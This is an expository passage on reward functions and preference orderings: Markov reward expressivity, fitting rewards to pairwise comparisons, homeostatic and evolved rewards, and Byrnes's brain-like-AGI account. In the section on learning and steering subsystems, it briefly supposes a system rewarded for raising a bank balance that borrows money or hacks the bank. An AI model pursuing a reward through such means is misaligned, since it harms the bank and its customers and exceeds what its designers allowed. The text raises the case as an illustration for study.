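A longer memory doesn't help when a preference violates one of the other four axioms. For example, a designer might want as much food as possible, provided the average safety score is not below zero. With payoffs from an example by Bowling and colleagues, plans A and B compare as follows, before and after mixing each equally with a plan C that scores 0 for food and 1 for safety.

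| Plan | Average food | Average safety | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | −1 | No |
| Half A, half C | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half B, half C | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

The designer prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But when each is mixed with C, both mixtures fall within the limit, and the designer prefers the one containing B because it yields more food. This reversal violates independence, so no reward of the kind in the hypothesis expresses the designer's preference.

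Strict priorities violate continuity instead. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider designers who rank any plan with a chance of an unsafe outcome below every safe plan. They prove that representing such preferences requires two numbers, which the agent compares in order. If survival comes first, the forager's river route scores (0.99, 6) and the field scores (0.80, 9). The agent chooses the river because its first number is higher, and it would compare the second numbers only if the first were tied.

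For a fixed list of routes, a single reward number can reproduce a strict priority of safety over food. Any tiger penalty above about 15.8 sends the forager to the river. But if two routes differed in risk by only one in a million and the riskier one offered 3 more in food, the penalty would have to exceed 3 million, so the designer would need to know in advance how small the differences in risk can get. Under a strict priority, however, the forager would starve rather than accept one extra chance in a million of meeting a tiger. Many designers who say "safety first" would not want that, and a large finite penalty represents their preferences more accurately.

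### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Designers often know which behaviour they would accept before they have any numbers in mind. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined three ways of stating a task without numbers:

- *A set of acceptable policies.* A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies tie for the highest expected total and every other policy scores lower.
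- *An ordering of policies*, possibly partial. The designer might call some policies great, some good and some forbidden, and leave the rest unranked.
- *An ordering of trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. One of their examples is to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else a subgoal in under twenty.

They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their clearest case has two states and two actions, and the only acceptable policies take different actions in the two states. For example, the forager might move back and forth between two camps and gather either berries or nuts at each. The designer wants both foods in the store and doesn't mind which food comes from which camp.

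If gathering berries at the first camp and nuts at the second is optimal, then berries must be a best choice at the first camp and nuts at the second. If the reverse policy is also optimal, then berries and nuts are both best choices at each camp. Any policy made up of best choices is optimal, so gathering berries at both camps is optimal too, and so is gathering nuts at both, although the designer wanted to exclude these two policies.

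Adjusting the rewards doesn't help. With a reward of 1 for every choice, all four policies earn 2 a round. Raising the reward for berries at the first camp to 2 brings berries-then-nuts to 3, but it does the same for berries at both camps, and the other acceptable policy still earns only 2.

The problem is again the fifth axiom, because which food is better at the second camp depends on what the forager gathered at the first. If the state recorded the last food, a reward for gathering something different would solve the problem. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that other ways of writing goals can also express this kind of ordering. They include *reward machines*, which are reward rules with a small memory, and *linear temporal logic*, a language of formulas about what must happen eventually or always. But linear temporal logic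 can't express some orderings that Markov rewards can, so neither can express everything the other does. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards used together can pick out any set of deterministic policies.

The problem with the two camps also arises in a task that looks less contrived, where a robot should always move in the same direction but may pick any direction. A reward that makes left, right, up and down all optimal in every square also makes it optimal to keep changing direction. Abel and colleagues also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor sample of what designers want, so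 these shares don't show how often a real task would have no Markov reward.

A designer can use the paper's algorithm to check whether any reward function fits a particular task. For each acceptable policy, and each policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state, the algorithm calculates how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, giving later visits less weight. A policy's expected total is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the matching reward, so the requirements form a linear program in which the acceptable policies must tie and each of their neighbours must fall short by some margin. The algorithm searches for the rewards that maximise this margin. If the maximum is above zero, it returns those rewards, and otherwise it reports that none exist. For the two camps it would report none because, whatever the rewards, the totals of the two acceptable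 policies add up to the same number as the totals of the two excluded ones.

Abel and colleagues tried the algorithm on a small grid with a flag worth +1 and a fire worth −1, where the agent slips sideways 35 per cent of the time. They counted only two policies as acceptable, both very cautious near the fire. A learner trained on the algorithm's reward quickly found one of them. With the ordinary reward of +1 and −1, the learner settled on slightly less cautious behaviour.

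The algorithm needs a complete description of the environment, which designers rarely have outside small problems. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both. A reward that a designer has checked in a simulator may therefore express a different task in another environment.

### Optimal policies without a reward

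An agent can have a best policy even when no reward expresses its goal. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) define the goal with a preference relation over distributions of trajectories instead of a reward. They assume finitely many observations and actions and a fixed number of steps. A policy is optimal if, after every history that could occur, no other policy would do better from then on.

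They prove that an optimal policy exists whenever the relation ranks every pair of attainable distributions, is transitive, and is *consistent*. Consistency means that if plan B is at least as good as plan A, then B mixed with any third plan is at least as good as A mixed with that plan in the same proportion. Independence also requires the converse, but the theorem needs neither the converse nor continuity.

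The proof works backwards from the last step, where the agent picks an action whose result is at least as good as any other. The agent then moves back one step and compares actions again, assuming that it will choose well afterwards. Consistency guarantees that improving one branch of the future never makes the whole plan worse. At every step the agent compares distributions, without needing a number for how good each one is.

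Strict priorities pass this test, so a forager that puts survival before food has an optimal policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues also give a rule for unacceptable risk. It ranks plans with no chance of disaster by expected score. All other plans rank below these and are ordered only by their chance of disaster. Two safe plans with different expected scores therefore become equally good if both acquire the same 1 per cent chance of disaster. This violates independence, but the rule is still consistent, so an optimal policy exists.

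A ranking that is only complete and transitive isn't enough, because it may leave no policy that is best at every time. In a forager version of their counterexample, nuts are bad in any plan made before the weather is known and good in any plan made after a sunny morning. The best plan at dawn is therefore never to gather nuts, but once the sun is out the best plan is to gather them.

The theorem shows designers that whether a goal has a best policy is a separate question from whether numbers can express the goal. But it guarantees only that a best policy exists. Comparing distributions over whole trajectories is impractical in all but small problems, and rewards have helped most with finding good policies.

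### The objection from incomparable values

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that they think researchers accept too readily. Abel is also an author of *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, and the objection builds on its theorem. Writing a goal as a Markov reward forces it to satisfy all five axioms, whether or not it should. Completeness rules out values that cannot be compared, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. Independence rules out common attitudes to risk, as in the *Allais paradox*, where many people prefer a certain prize to a gamble but reverse their choice when both options become much less likely to pay. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan don't want to abandon reward, but they ask designers to notice what it excludes and to consider other ways of writing goals.

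Bowling and colleagues had already given part of an answer by distinguishing people's goals from how people behave when pursuing them. People do make the choices Allais described, but a designer need not want a machine to make them. If the designer does want the machine to be cautious, adding memory to the state can sometimes make it so, as with the variance penalty.

Completeness is harder to answer, but a system that acts has to do something even when its designer has no preference. Suppose a designer accepts every value from −100 to −12 for a tiger, and so has no preference between the river and the field. The designer can write −50, and the forager will take the river, which the designer accepts. The forager will also never choose a route that is worse than another under every accepted value, because −50 is one of those values. A reward can therefore replace a partial ordering for choosing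 acceptable actions.

The reward function does not preserve the gap in the designer's ordering. At −50 the river scores 5.5 and the field −1, so the forager would give up half a meal to switch from the field to the river, although its designer has no preference between them. This matters a great deal for safety proposals that rely on the system having no preference between two outcomes, as Thornley's shutdown proposal does. The objection therefore shows that rewards cannot express every goal, but it gives most designers little reason to stop using them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), which looks for other kinds of goal in evolved organisms, likewise does not contest the reward hypothesis on its own terms.

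### Fitting a reward to comparisons

People can rank some outcomes easily but struggle to assign numbers to them. Abel and colleagues repeat an observation by Michael Littman and co-authors that it is hard to put a dollar figure on a robot scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. A designer can instead show people pairs of outcomes, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to the answers. Developers of language models do this with pairs of replies.

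The standard formula is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each outcome $y$ in a situation $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and assumes that the probability of someone preferring $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a larger gap brings it closer to one. Training picks the scores that minimise

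$$-\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big),$$

where $y_i^+$ is the preferred outcome in the $i$-th comparison and $y_i^-$ is the other. This is the same log loss that trains a forecaster, except that the events to predict are people's choices.

Suppose 80 of 100 villagers prefer fish to nuts, and 75 of 100 prefer nuts to berries, so the odds are 4 to 1 and 3 to 1. The best-fitting gaps between their scores are the logarithms of these odds, 1.39 and 1.10. If berries score 0, nuts score 1.10 and fish 2.48, and a learner can use these numbers as its reward. The scores also predict the result of a comparison that nobody has made, between fish and berries. The odds for fish should be 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, so about 92 villagers in 100 should prefer it. If only 60 do, the model does not fit these villagers.

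The magnitudes come entirely from disagreement. If all 100 villagers prefer eleven fish to ten, a larger gap between the scores always fits slightly better, so no finite gap fits best, even though the gain is a single fish. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes learning how strong preferences are, notes the classical condition for a finite best fit, which is that a chain of wins must lead from any outcome to any other. Even then, the scores are fixed only up to an added constant.

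### When the fit recovers the ordering

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves exactly when people's choices fit such scores. Each outcome must have a positive number $h$ such that the odds of preferring one outcome to another equal the ratio of their numbers. For the villagers, $h$ would be 12 for fish, 3 for nuts and 1 for berries. The condition holds, for instance, if the preferred outcomes in the data come from a good source and the rejected ones from an independent bad source, as a designer can arrange when generating examples. When the condition holds and the model can represent the right scores, minimising the loss recovers the true choice probabilities for every pair compared in the data.

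When the condition fails, training still returns scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the predictions from these scores come as close as possible to the true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The scores can therefore depend on which pairs the designer asked about.

When preferences form a cycle, the scores can depend on how often the designer asks about each pair. Suppose 80 per cent of the villagers prefer fish to nuts, 80 per cent prefer nuts to berries and 80 per cent prefer berries to fish. If the designer asks about each pair equally often, all three foods get the same score. If the designer asks about fish and nuts twice as often as the other pairs, the scores become about 0.24 for fish, 0 for berries and −0.24 for nuts. Asking most often about another pair would give a different order, although the villagers' preferences haven't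 changed. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that people's preferences can form cycles when different attributes decide different comparisons.

The fit can also go against what most people want even when nobody's preferences are cyclic. Suppose three of five villagers rank fish above nuts above berries, and the other two rank nuts above berries above fish. A majority prefers fish to each of the other foods. But if the designer compares all pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are 1.55 for nuts, 1.24 for fish and 0 for berries, so a forager trained on them would gather nuts. This happens because the fit ranks options in the same order as the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each rival it beats on each ballot, and nuts beat berries on all five. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports this link to the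 Borda count from earlier work, along with a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy that reweighting the comparisons can make the fit respect majorities in cases like this one.

Voting theorists disagree about which rule is best, so neither nuts nor fish is the wrong answer here. But a designer who fits one reward to many people has chosen a voting rule, perhaps without noticing. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also reports a proof that comparing two options at a time cannot identify the groups among the judges. For example, an 80–20 split could come from two groups with firm preferences or from a hundred people who all waver. Identifying the groups requires rankings of three or more options.

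*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four replies in two groups of two. The average log-odds favour the first group, but the best-fitting reward gives that group the lower average score. People prefer the first group's reply in only one of the four comparisons between the groups, but they do so by 98 to 2, which is enough to make the average log-odds favour that group. When people's choices don't fit the model, which group they prefer overall can depend on how those choices are summarised.

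Incomparable options cause a further problem because most studies make people choose between them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls the current procedure "flawed from the start" for this reason. Suppose judges can't compare fish with grain, so they choose by tossing a coin. Ten fish will tie with a sack of grain, and so will eleven. The model must then rate ten fish and eleven fish equally, although no judge thinks they are equally good. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) instead lets the judge report that two options are incomparable, and studies how well a learner can do with the resulting partial ordering.

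A designer can also infer a reward from what people do, and there too mistakes reveal how strong a preference is. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who watches somebody still learning what they like. If the observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can identify the best action, but no method is guaranteed to recover the full reward. For example, if a forager soon goes to the river every day, the observer can tell that the river is best, but not whether the field is slightly worse or much worse. Recovering the full reward becomes possible if the learner keeps choosing worse options at a rate that depends on how much worse they are, and the observer fixes the sum of the rewards.

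All these proofs are about recovering the preferences behind people's choices, and those preferences may rest on ignorance. If the villagers have never heard of tigers, the forager will cross the field even with a reward function that fits their comparisons perfectly.

### Choosing a form for the ordering

A hand-written reward is best where somebody can measure success and is willing to put numbers on the alternatives, as in a game or a delivery with a deadline. Anyone can read it and object to a number, and it doesn't depend on judges who may be inconsistent. Markov rewards also suit dynamic programming, which works backwards from later states and underlies much planning and learning. Abel and Ho point out that much of the history of Markov rewards has more to do with such computational advantages than with what the rewards can express. Before training, the designer should work out how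 many meals would offset a tiger attack under the chosen numbers, and whether the value of a step depends on earlier steps that the state leaves out.

If people can recognise a good outcome but can't give it a number, a fitted reward is the better choice. It needs comparisons that link all the outcomes and judges who know what the outcomes involve. The designer should hold back some pairs and check the predictions against them, as with fish and berries above. If the predictions are far off, the choices don't fit a single score, and collecting more answers to the same questions won't change that.

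A bare preference relation avoids inventing numbers, so it is the natural form for strict priorities, options that should stay unranked and preferences that run in cycles. Strict priorities are the easiest to use, because Shakerinava and colleagues show that optimal policies for them keep many of the convenient properties of ordinary rewards. For cycles, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes *Nash learning*, which treats training as a game between two players and looks for a policy that no rival beats in more than half of comparisons. With the villagers' cyclic tastes, that policy gathers each food a third of the time. Unranked options are the hardest case, because Colaço Carr and colleagues assume a complete ranking for their guarantee, and the agent also needs a rule to keep it from trading ten fish for nine.

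For most tasks, it makes sense to start with a written or fitted reward and replace it only when it cannot express a specific preference. If it fails because the state lacks memory, enlarging the state is usually simpler than adopting a new kind of goal. If the designer would refuse a trade no matter what it gained in return, or wants the system to have no preference between two results, a single number is the wrong form, and more careful tuning will not fix it.

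## Taking the ordering from biological drives

A hungry wild rat works for food and a cold one works for warmth, though nobody has written a reward function for them or asked them to compare outcomes in pairs. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield call this the *reward paradox*. A program that plays a video game can read its score directly, but an animal's environment provides no score. The animal senses an apple's colour, smell and taste, and its own brain has to work out that they are good.

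One of the earliest explanations is that the ordering comes from the body. A *drive* is an inborn signal, such as hunger, that grows as a bodily variable moves away from its *set point*, the level that suits the body best. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) turned this idea into a reward function that a learning algorithm can use.

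### Reward as a fall in drive

Suppose the body has $N$ variables, such as energy, water and temperature. At time $t$ the $i$-th variable is at level $h_{i,t}$, and its set point is $h_i^*$. Keramati and Gutkin define the drive of the whole bodily state $H_t$ as its distance from the set points:

$$D(H_t)=\sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|h_i^{*}-h_{i,t}\right|^{n}}.$$

If eating or drinking changes the body by $K_t$, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

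$$r(H_t,K_t)=D(H_t)-D(H_t+K_t).$$

The drive ranks bodily states, with lower drives better, and the reward measures movement up that ranking. The constants $m$ and $n$ determine how steeply the drive rises. With $m=n=2$ it is ordinary straight-line distance, but Keramati and Gutkin need $n>m>1$ to match how animals behave. If $n=4$ and $m=2$, the drive from a single variable is the square of its deviation. The same meal, which adds 2 units of energy, then has these rewards:

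| Energy below set point | Drive before the meal | Drive after the meal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The meal is worth three times as much to the hungriest animal as to the nearly fed one, and it makes the full animal worse off by pushing its energy past the set point. If both exponents were 1, the meal would be worth 2 to either of the hungry animals. In experiments that Keramati and Gutkin cite, rats had to work harder for each successive portion of food, and hungrier rats gave up later.

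Under the formula, one unmet need also lowers the value of meeting another. If the hungriest animal is also 10 units short of water, its drive is 141.4 before the meal and 118.7 after it, so the meal is worth only 22.7. Keramati and Gutkin compare this with findings that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

It also follows that an animal will prefer a certain meal to a gamble with the same average amount of food. For the animal that is 10 units short of energy, a certain meal of 2 units is worth 36, while an even chance of 4 units or nothing is worth only 32.

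### Why seeking reward keeps the body stable

A reward for reducing hunger might seem to encourage an animal to starve itself first, so that it has more hunger to reduce. Discounting prevents this. With a discount of $\gamma$ per step, the total reward over an endless life is

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}D_t.$$

The animal can't change $D_0$, its initial drive. So if $\gamma$ is below 1, the behavior that earns the most discounted reward also minimizes the discounted sum of future drives. Keramati and Gutkin prove this in continuous time.

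Suppose an animal is 4 units short of energy. If it eats its fill immediately, its reward is 16. If it first starves until it is 10 units short and then eats its fill, it loses 84 and gains 100, so its total reward without discounting is still 16. With a discount of 0.9, the later gain shrinks to 90, and starving first yields only 6.

An animal that learns from this reward can also act before its body is out of balance. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, researchers gave animals a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature disappeared over eight days. When the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent that could warm itself after the cue learned the same response, because warming early reduced the later deviation from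 normal temperature.

Learning by trial and error is dangerous if some errors are fatal. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point and did not know which direction was better. In 1,500 steps, none got more than 61 units from the set point. Agents moving at random soon returned to places they had already been, and if they had stepped in the wrong direction from there, they had already learned that the step was bad. This is only partly reassuring, because each action moved the agents by a single unit and they could always step back, whereas an animal that meets a tiger may die from one mistake.

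### Rewards that depend on taste

Digestion takes time, but dopamine neurons, which carry a learning signal in the brain, respond to unexpected food immediately. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that the brain estimates what food will do to the body from its taste and smell, and computes the reward from that estimate.

One test of this idea is an experiment with thirsty animals that had learned to use a green key to get water. The researchers disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. For one group, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and the animals soon switched to it. For the other group, it sent the same amount through a tube into the stomach, and the animals showed no interest in it. Taste made the key attractive, but when water came by both routes, the total amount determined when the animals had had enough.

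The same estimate could explain why hungry animals work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. If so, they act on an ordering of the bodily states they expect, and a misleading taste can lead them to rank a useless food highly. Keramati and Gutkin's link between reward and stability holds only when the estimate is right on average.

Juechems and Summerfield note that theories based purely on reducing drives lost favour because animals also consume things they don't need. Some keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs. A misleading taste doesn't explain this as well as it explains why animals consume saccharin, because the basic formula counts eating as a loss for a full animal, however nourishing the food seems. Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some behaviour, such as taking another bite of dessert when full.

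The theory has nevertheless proved useful. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) uses it to explain how dopamine responses to salt vary with the body's need for sodium, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) uses it to model feeding over longer periods.

### Evolving a reward function

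A formula based on set points still needs someone or something to choose them. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution adjusts the set points and exponents, and other researchers have studied how evolution could produce a whole reward function.

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether simulated creatures could learn when natural selection was the only feedback. Each creature inherited one network that rated its situation and another that chose its actions. The rating network stayed the same for life, while the action network learned to bring about situations with higher ratings. Populations that both evolved and learned survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations that did only one.

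These creatures' ratings of situations came from selection, not from a designer. Ratings spread when they helped creatures leave more descendants. Selection therefore applied an ordering over numbers of descendants, but the ordering it gave each creature was over situations the creature could sense during its life.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, studied why those two orderings should differ. They distinguished an agent's *fitness*, which measures how well its whole life has gone, from the reward it learns from. They searched through many reward functions, let an agent learn with each, and compared the agents' fitness. In one environment, only avoiding hunger counts towards fitness, but the agent must also drink because it can't eat while thirsty. The candidate rewards could depend on thirst as well as hunger, and the best one produced a fitter agent than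 a reward equal to fitness did.

A reward equal to fitness gives a thirsty agent nothing for drinking. The agent has to find water and then food by chance before it can learn that drinking helps it eat. A reward that accounts for thirst can guide the agent sooner. Evolution could therefore supply rewards that work across many environments, and each animal could learn which actions lead to those rewards in its own environment.

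*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulates births and deaths among agents that inherit mutated reward functions and learn from them. Too much food stopped the rewards from evolving, presumably because agents with poor rewards also survived. When food was scarcer or moved occasionally, the agents evolved smaller rewards for movement. Their rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food. The simulated worlds are very simple, but the results suggest that evolution shapes an ordering closely only where mistakes reduce survival or reproduction.

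### A map and something to judge it

If evolution supplies an animal's ordering, the brain still has to combine it with what the animal learns about the world. In his book *A Thousand Brains*, Jeff Hawkins assigns the ordering and the learning to different parts of the brain. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, learns a model of the world. Hawkins argues that this model, like a map, shows how to reach a place but doesn't provide a motive for going there.

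Hawkins illustrates this with a hungry animal facing the forager's choice between the river and the field. The neocortex supplies both routes without favouring either. Older parts of the brain produce the hunger, and when the animal thinks of the field, they react to the tigers there and suppress the plan. Hawkins concludes that a machine modelled on the neocortex would have no motives unless its designers deliberately added some, and he thinks such a machine is unlikely to pursue a harmful goal without people being able to stop it.

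The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that goals are separate from modelling. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: Two subsystems* (revised 2026), he objects that Hawkins has shown only that one component is harmless. "A cortex by itself was never the plan!" he writes. Hawkins says that nobody would want to send construction robots to Mars and find them lying in the sun. A useful robot needs something to judge its plans, and Byrnes asks what algorithm the designer should use for that.

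A judge that understood plans as well as the neocortex does would need motives of its own, which would raise the same question. Byrnes therefore expects the judge to be fairly simple. But a simple judge can't tell what most plans are about. If the robot runs out of lubricant while building a machine to make oxygen, the judge has to favour ideas for finding more lubricant, although it has no concept of lubricant.

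He answers that value spreads backwards from ends to means. The judge starts by rating a finished Mars colony as good. When the robot's model represents the oxygen machine as a step towards the colony, the judge records that pattern of activity as good too. Value then spreads from the machine to the gear it needs, and from the gear to the lubricant. The judge only has to store which patterns led to other good patterns.

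The standard method for learning a value function works in a similar way. Suppose a forager cuts a stick, uses it to build a trap, and catches a fish worth 10. The forager starts by valuing the stick and the trap at zero. Each time it goes through these steps, it moves each of those values halfway towards the value of what comes next.

| Times through the sequence | Value of the stick | Value of the trap |
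|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.75 |

After catching three fish, an agent comes to value cutting a stick, though only fish carry a reward. Byrnes wants a robot to learn values this way in imagination, so that it can value a lubricant before ever using one. But learned values can drift from the reward they came from, and the designer still has to work out how to make the judge recognise a good Mars colony in the first place.

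### Learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes develops this division into a theory of the brain. The part he calls the *learning subsystem* makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum. Its outputs start out useless and improve with experience. Genes largely specify the *steering subsystem*, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It runs instincts directly and sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. In his theory, squirrels and humans learn different things partly because their steering subsystems reward different things, such as burying nuts for squirrels and gaining social status for humans.

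Each subsystem needs its own sensory processing. A dark shape growing in the upper part of a mouse's view often means that a bird is diving, and mice instinctively run from it. The genes can't connect this instinct to the visual cortex, because they can't specify in advance which neurons there will come to represent birds. The mouse's brainstem therefore has a simple detector of its own. No such detector could have evolved for debt or soy sauce, so the steering subsystem has no direct access to what those concepts mean.

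Byrnes suggests that a large set of learned predictors connects the two subsystems. Each predicts one signal that the steering subsystem already uses, such as a sweet taste or a release of stress hormone. If a person thinks about eating a sweet, one predictor indicates that they are likely to taste sugar soon. The steering subsystem can combine such predictions with its own information about hunger and strengthen or suppress the thought, even though it has no concept of a sweet.

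An experiment with very salty water shows why separate predictions might be useful. Rats learned to avoid a cue that signalled an unpleasantly strong dose of salt. When the researchers later deprived them of salt, the rats approached the cue before they had tasted the solution in their new state. A single stored value for the cue would still have been negative. If the rat's brain also stores the prediction "salt soon", the steering subsystem can evaluate salt according to the body's present needs. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory to explain how the brain could adjust learned values to bodily state.

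Social motives are harder to explain this way. The learning subsystem can work out whether someone is popular, but the steering subsystem has to make popularity matter. Byrnes has proposed explanations but considers the problem unsolved. An engineer who wants to copy human kindness into a machine would need to copy the circuits that researchers understand least.

An engineer could instead invent a drive, such as Byrnes's example of a reward for increasing a bank balance. This would work well until the system could borrow money or hack into the bank. He also argues that a machine could be highly intelligent without any human social instincts, because some people with psychopathic traits plan and reason very well while caring little about others.

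### Objections to an old brain and a new brain

Neuroscientists object to Hawkins's division into an "old brain" and a "new brain", which resembles the *triune brain* theory that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. In that theory, evolution added an emotional brain on top of a reptilian one, then the neocortex on top of both. But the earliest vertebrates had precursors of all three layers half a billion years ago, and birds and reptiles have a structure, the pallium, that is closely related to the mammalian neocortex.

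The parts of the brain that Hawkins calls "old" are also involved in thinking. The thalamus, hippocampus and cerebellum contribute to abilities that he credits to the neocortex. Loops from the cortex through the basal ganglia and back appear to help select thoughts as well as movements. An engineer who copied only the neocortex might therefore leave out some of the mechanisms of intelligence.

Byrnes accepts these objections and divides the brain into two subsystems according to whether each part learns from scratch, regardless of its evolutionary age. This puts the amygdala and most of the basal ganglia in the learning subsystem, although popular accounts often treat them as primitive. He thinks both subsystems have been evolving since before the first vertebrates and points to a similar arrangement in fruit flies.

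Byrnes's version survives the evolutionary objections, but it remains a hypothesis. A critic could argue that the cortex learns to evaluate as well as to model, which would make the two functions inseparable in an adult brain. Byrnes replies that a system starting from scratch has nothing in it that makes friends good and lions bad rather than the reverse. This shows that the ordering must originally come from outside the learner, but not that it stays outside once learning has begun.

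Byrnes also finds a contradiction in Hawkins's book. Hawkins writes that the neocortex has no values, yet he hopes that "we", meaning the model of ourselves in the neocortex, will overcome the old brain's urges. A neocortex without values would have no basis for resisting hunger. On Byrnes's view, the wish to resist hunger ultimately comes from the same source as hunger. For example, someone may like the thought of eating a sweet and dislike the thought of being a person who gives in to sweets, and both reactions stem from innate drives.

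### One code for value or many needs

Keramati and Gutkin's formula combines hunger and thirst into one number, so it can rank any two bodily states. Juechems and Summerfield doubt that the brain reduces everything to a common currency. They propose that it keeps track of many needs separately and acts on whichever is currently greatest. They also think that people acquire new set points for things such as savings, status or moral worth. A student who wants to be a lawyer can study for the next exam because it brings her closer to law school, without comparing every possible career at each decision.

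In one of their experiments, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Their payment depended on the animal they had fewer of, so with two lions and six elephants they earned 2. People's choices depended about equally on how many animals each offer contained and on which animal they had fewer of. Activity in one region at the front of the brain tracked how far a choice corrected the imbalance, and activity in a nearby region tracked the imbalance itself. These results fit the idea of separate needs, although Juechems and Summerfield point out that the experiment converted both animals into money.

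An agent that acts on its greatest need still orders outcomes. Suppose one plan would leave a forager 6 units short of food and 2 short of water, and another would leave it 5 short of each. The forager would rank the second plan higher because its largest shortage is smaller, although ranking by total shortage would favor the first. The brain also has to put food and water on a common scale to tell which shortage is largest, so this proposal needs more of a common currency than it first appears to.

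In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, Shenhav argues that feelings are the only form of value that drives motivated behaviour. By *affect* he means any feeling that is better or worse than another, including mild satisfaction with lunch. In his account, people imagine possible futures, anticipate how those futures would feel, and act to make the better ones more likely. Someone writing a grant proposal keeps working because missing the deadline would feel bad, and Shenhav sees no need for a separate goal to keep them working.

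*The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (Hadi, 2026) reports an argument that Shenhav made in March 2026. People value wine and food along different dimensions, but Shenhav thinks all these values share one code. If the brain pursued utility, information and control as separate objectives, something would have to decide between them, and it would need a standard of its own, much as an intelligent judge would in Byrnes's argument.

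A fixed rule, such as survival always coming before food, could settle some conflicts without a decision-maker. Shenhav replies that human priorities don't seem fixed, since people endure hunger and pain for social goals. His paper leaves more room for separate values than his talk did. It allows that feelings may influence actions in parallel, without the brain first converting them to a common currency. An animal built that way might have no overall ranking of its options, and its actions would result from the competing influences.

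At the talk, Rosa Cao asked whether a reinforcement learning researcher could just call affect the reward and carry on as before. Shenhav agreed that his theory isn't a radical change for someone who already accepts a single value function. He sees the main difference in planning, where his theory requires people only to evaluate a few outcomes that come to mind, rather than compute values in advance for every action. This difference matters little to whether an acting system needs an ordering, since feelings that are better or worse already provide one.

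Another participant, Eli Sennesh, suggested that affect has no best possible value, and Shenhav agreed. Someone who follows affect would then always be able to hope to feel better, whereas an animal at its set point is already at the best value and has nothing to gain from more food.

The evidence for Shenhav's theory is still thin. Hadi reports that when people listed their plans for the day, how bad they would feel about not doing something was a better predictor of what they pursued than how good they would feel about doing it. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* (2025) found that brain circuits that predict behaviour also predict affect, which fits Shenhav's theory but doesn't show that affect causes the behaviour. Parr (2026), in *Affect, Learning, and Choice*, found initial evidence that good and bad feelings represent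 value, but concludes that they guide behaviour alongside external rewards.

### Curiosity, empowerment and occupancy

An agent can generate some rewards itself, for example when it encounters something new. These rewards don't depend on food, safety or anything else it obtains from the world, but they still rank outcomes. Barto, Singh and Lewis trace work on such *intrinsic motivation* in reinforcement learning to the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced methods for artificial curiosity.

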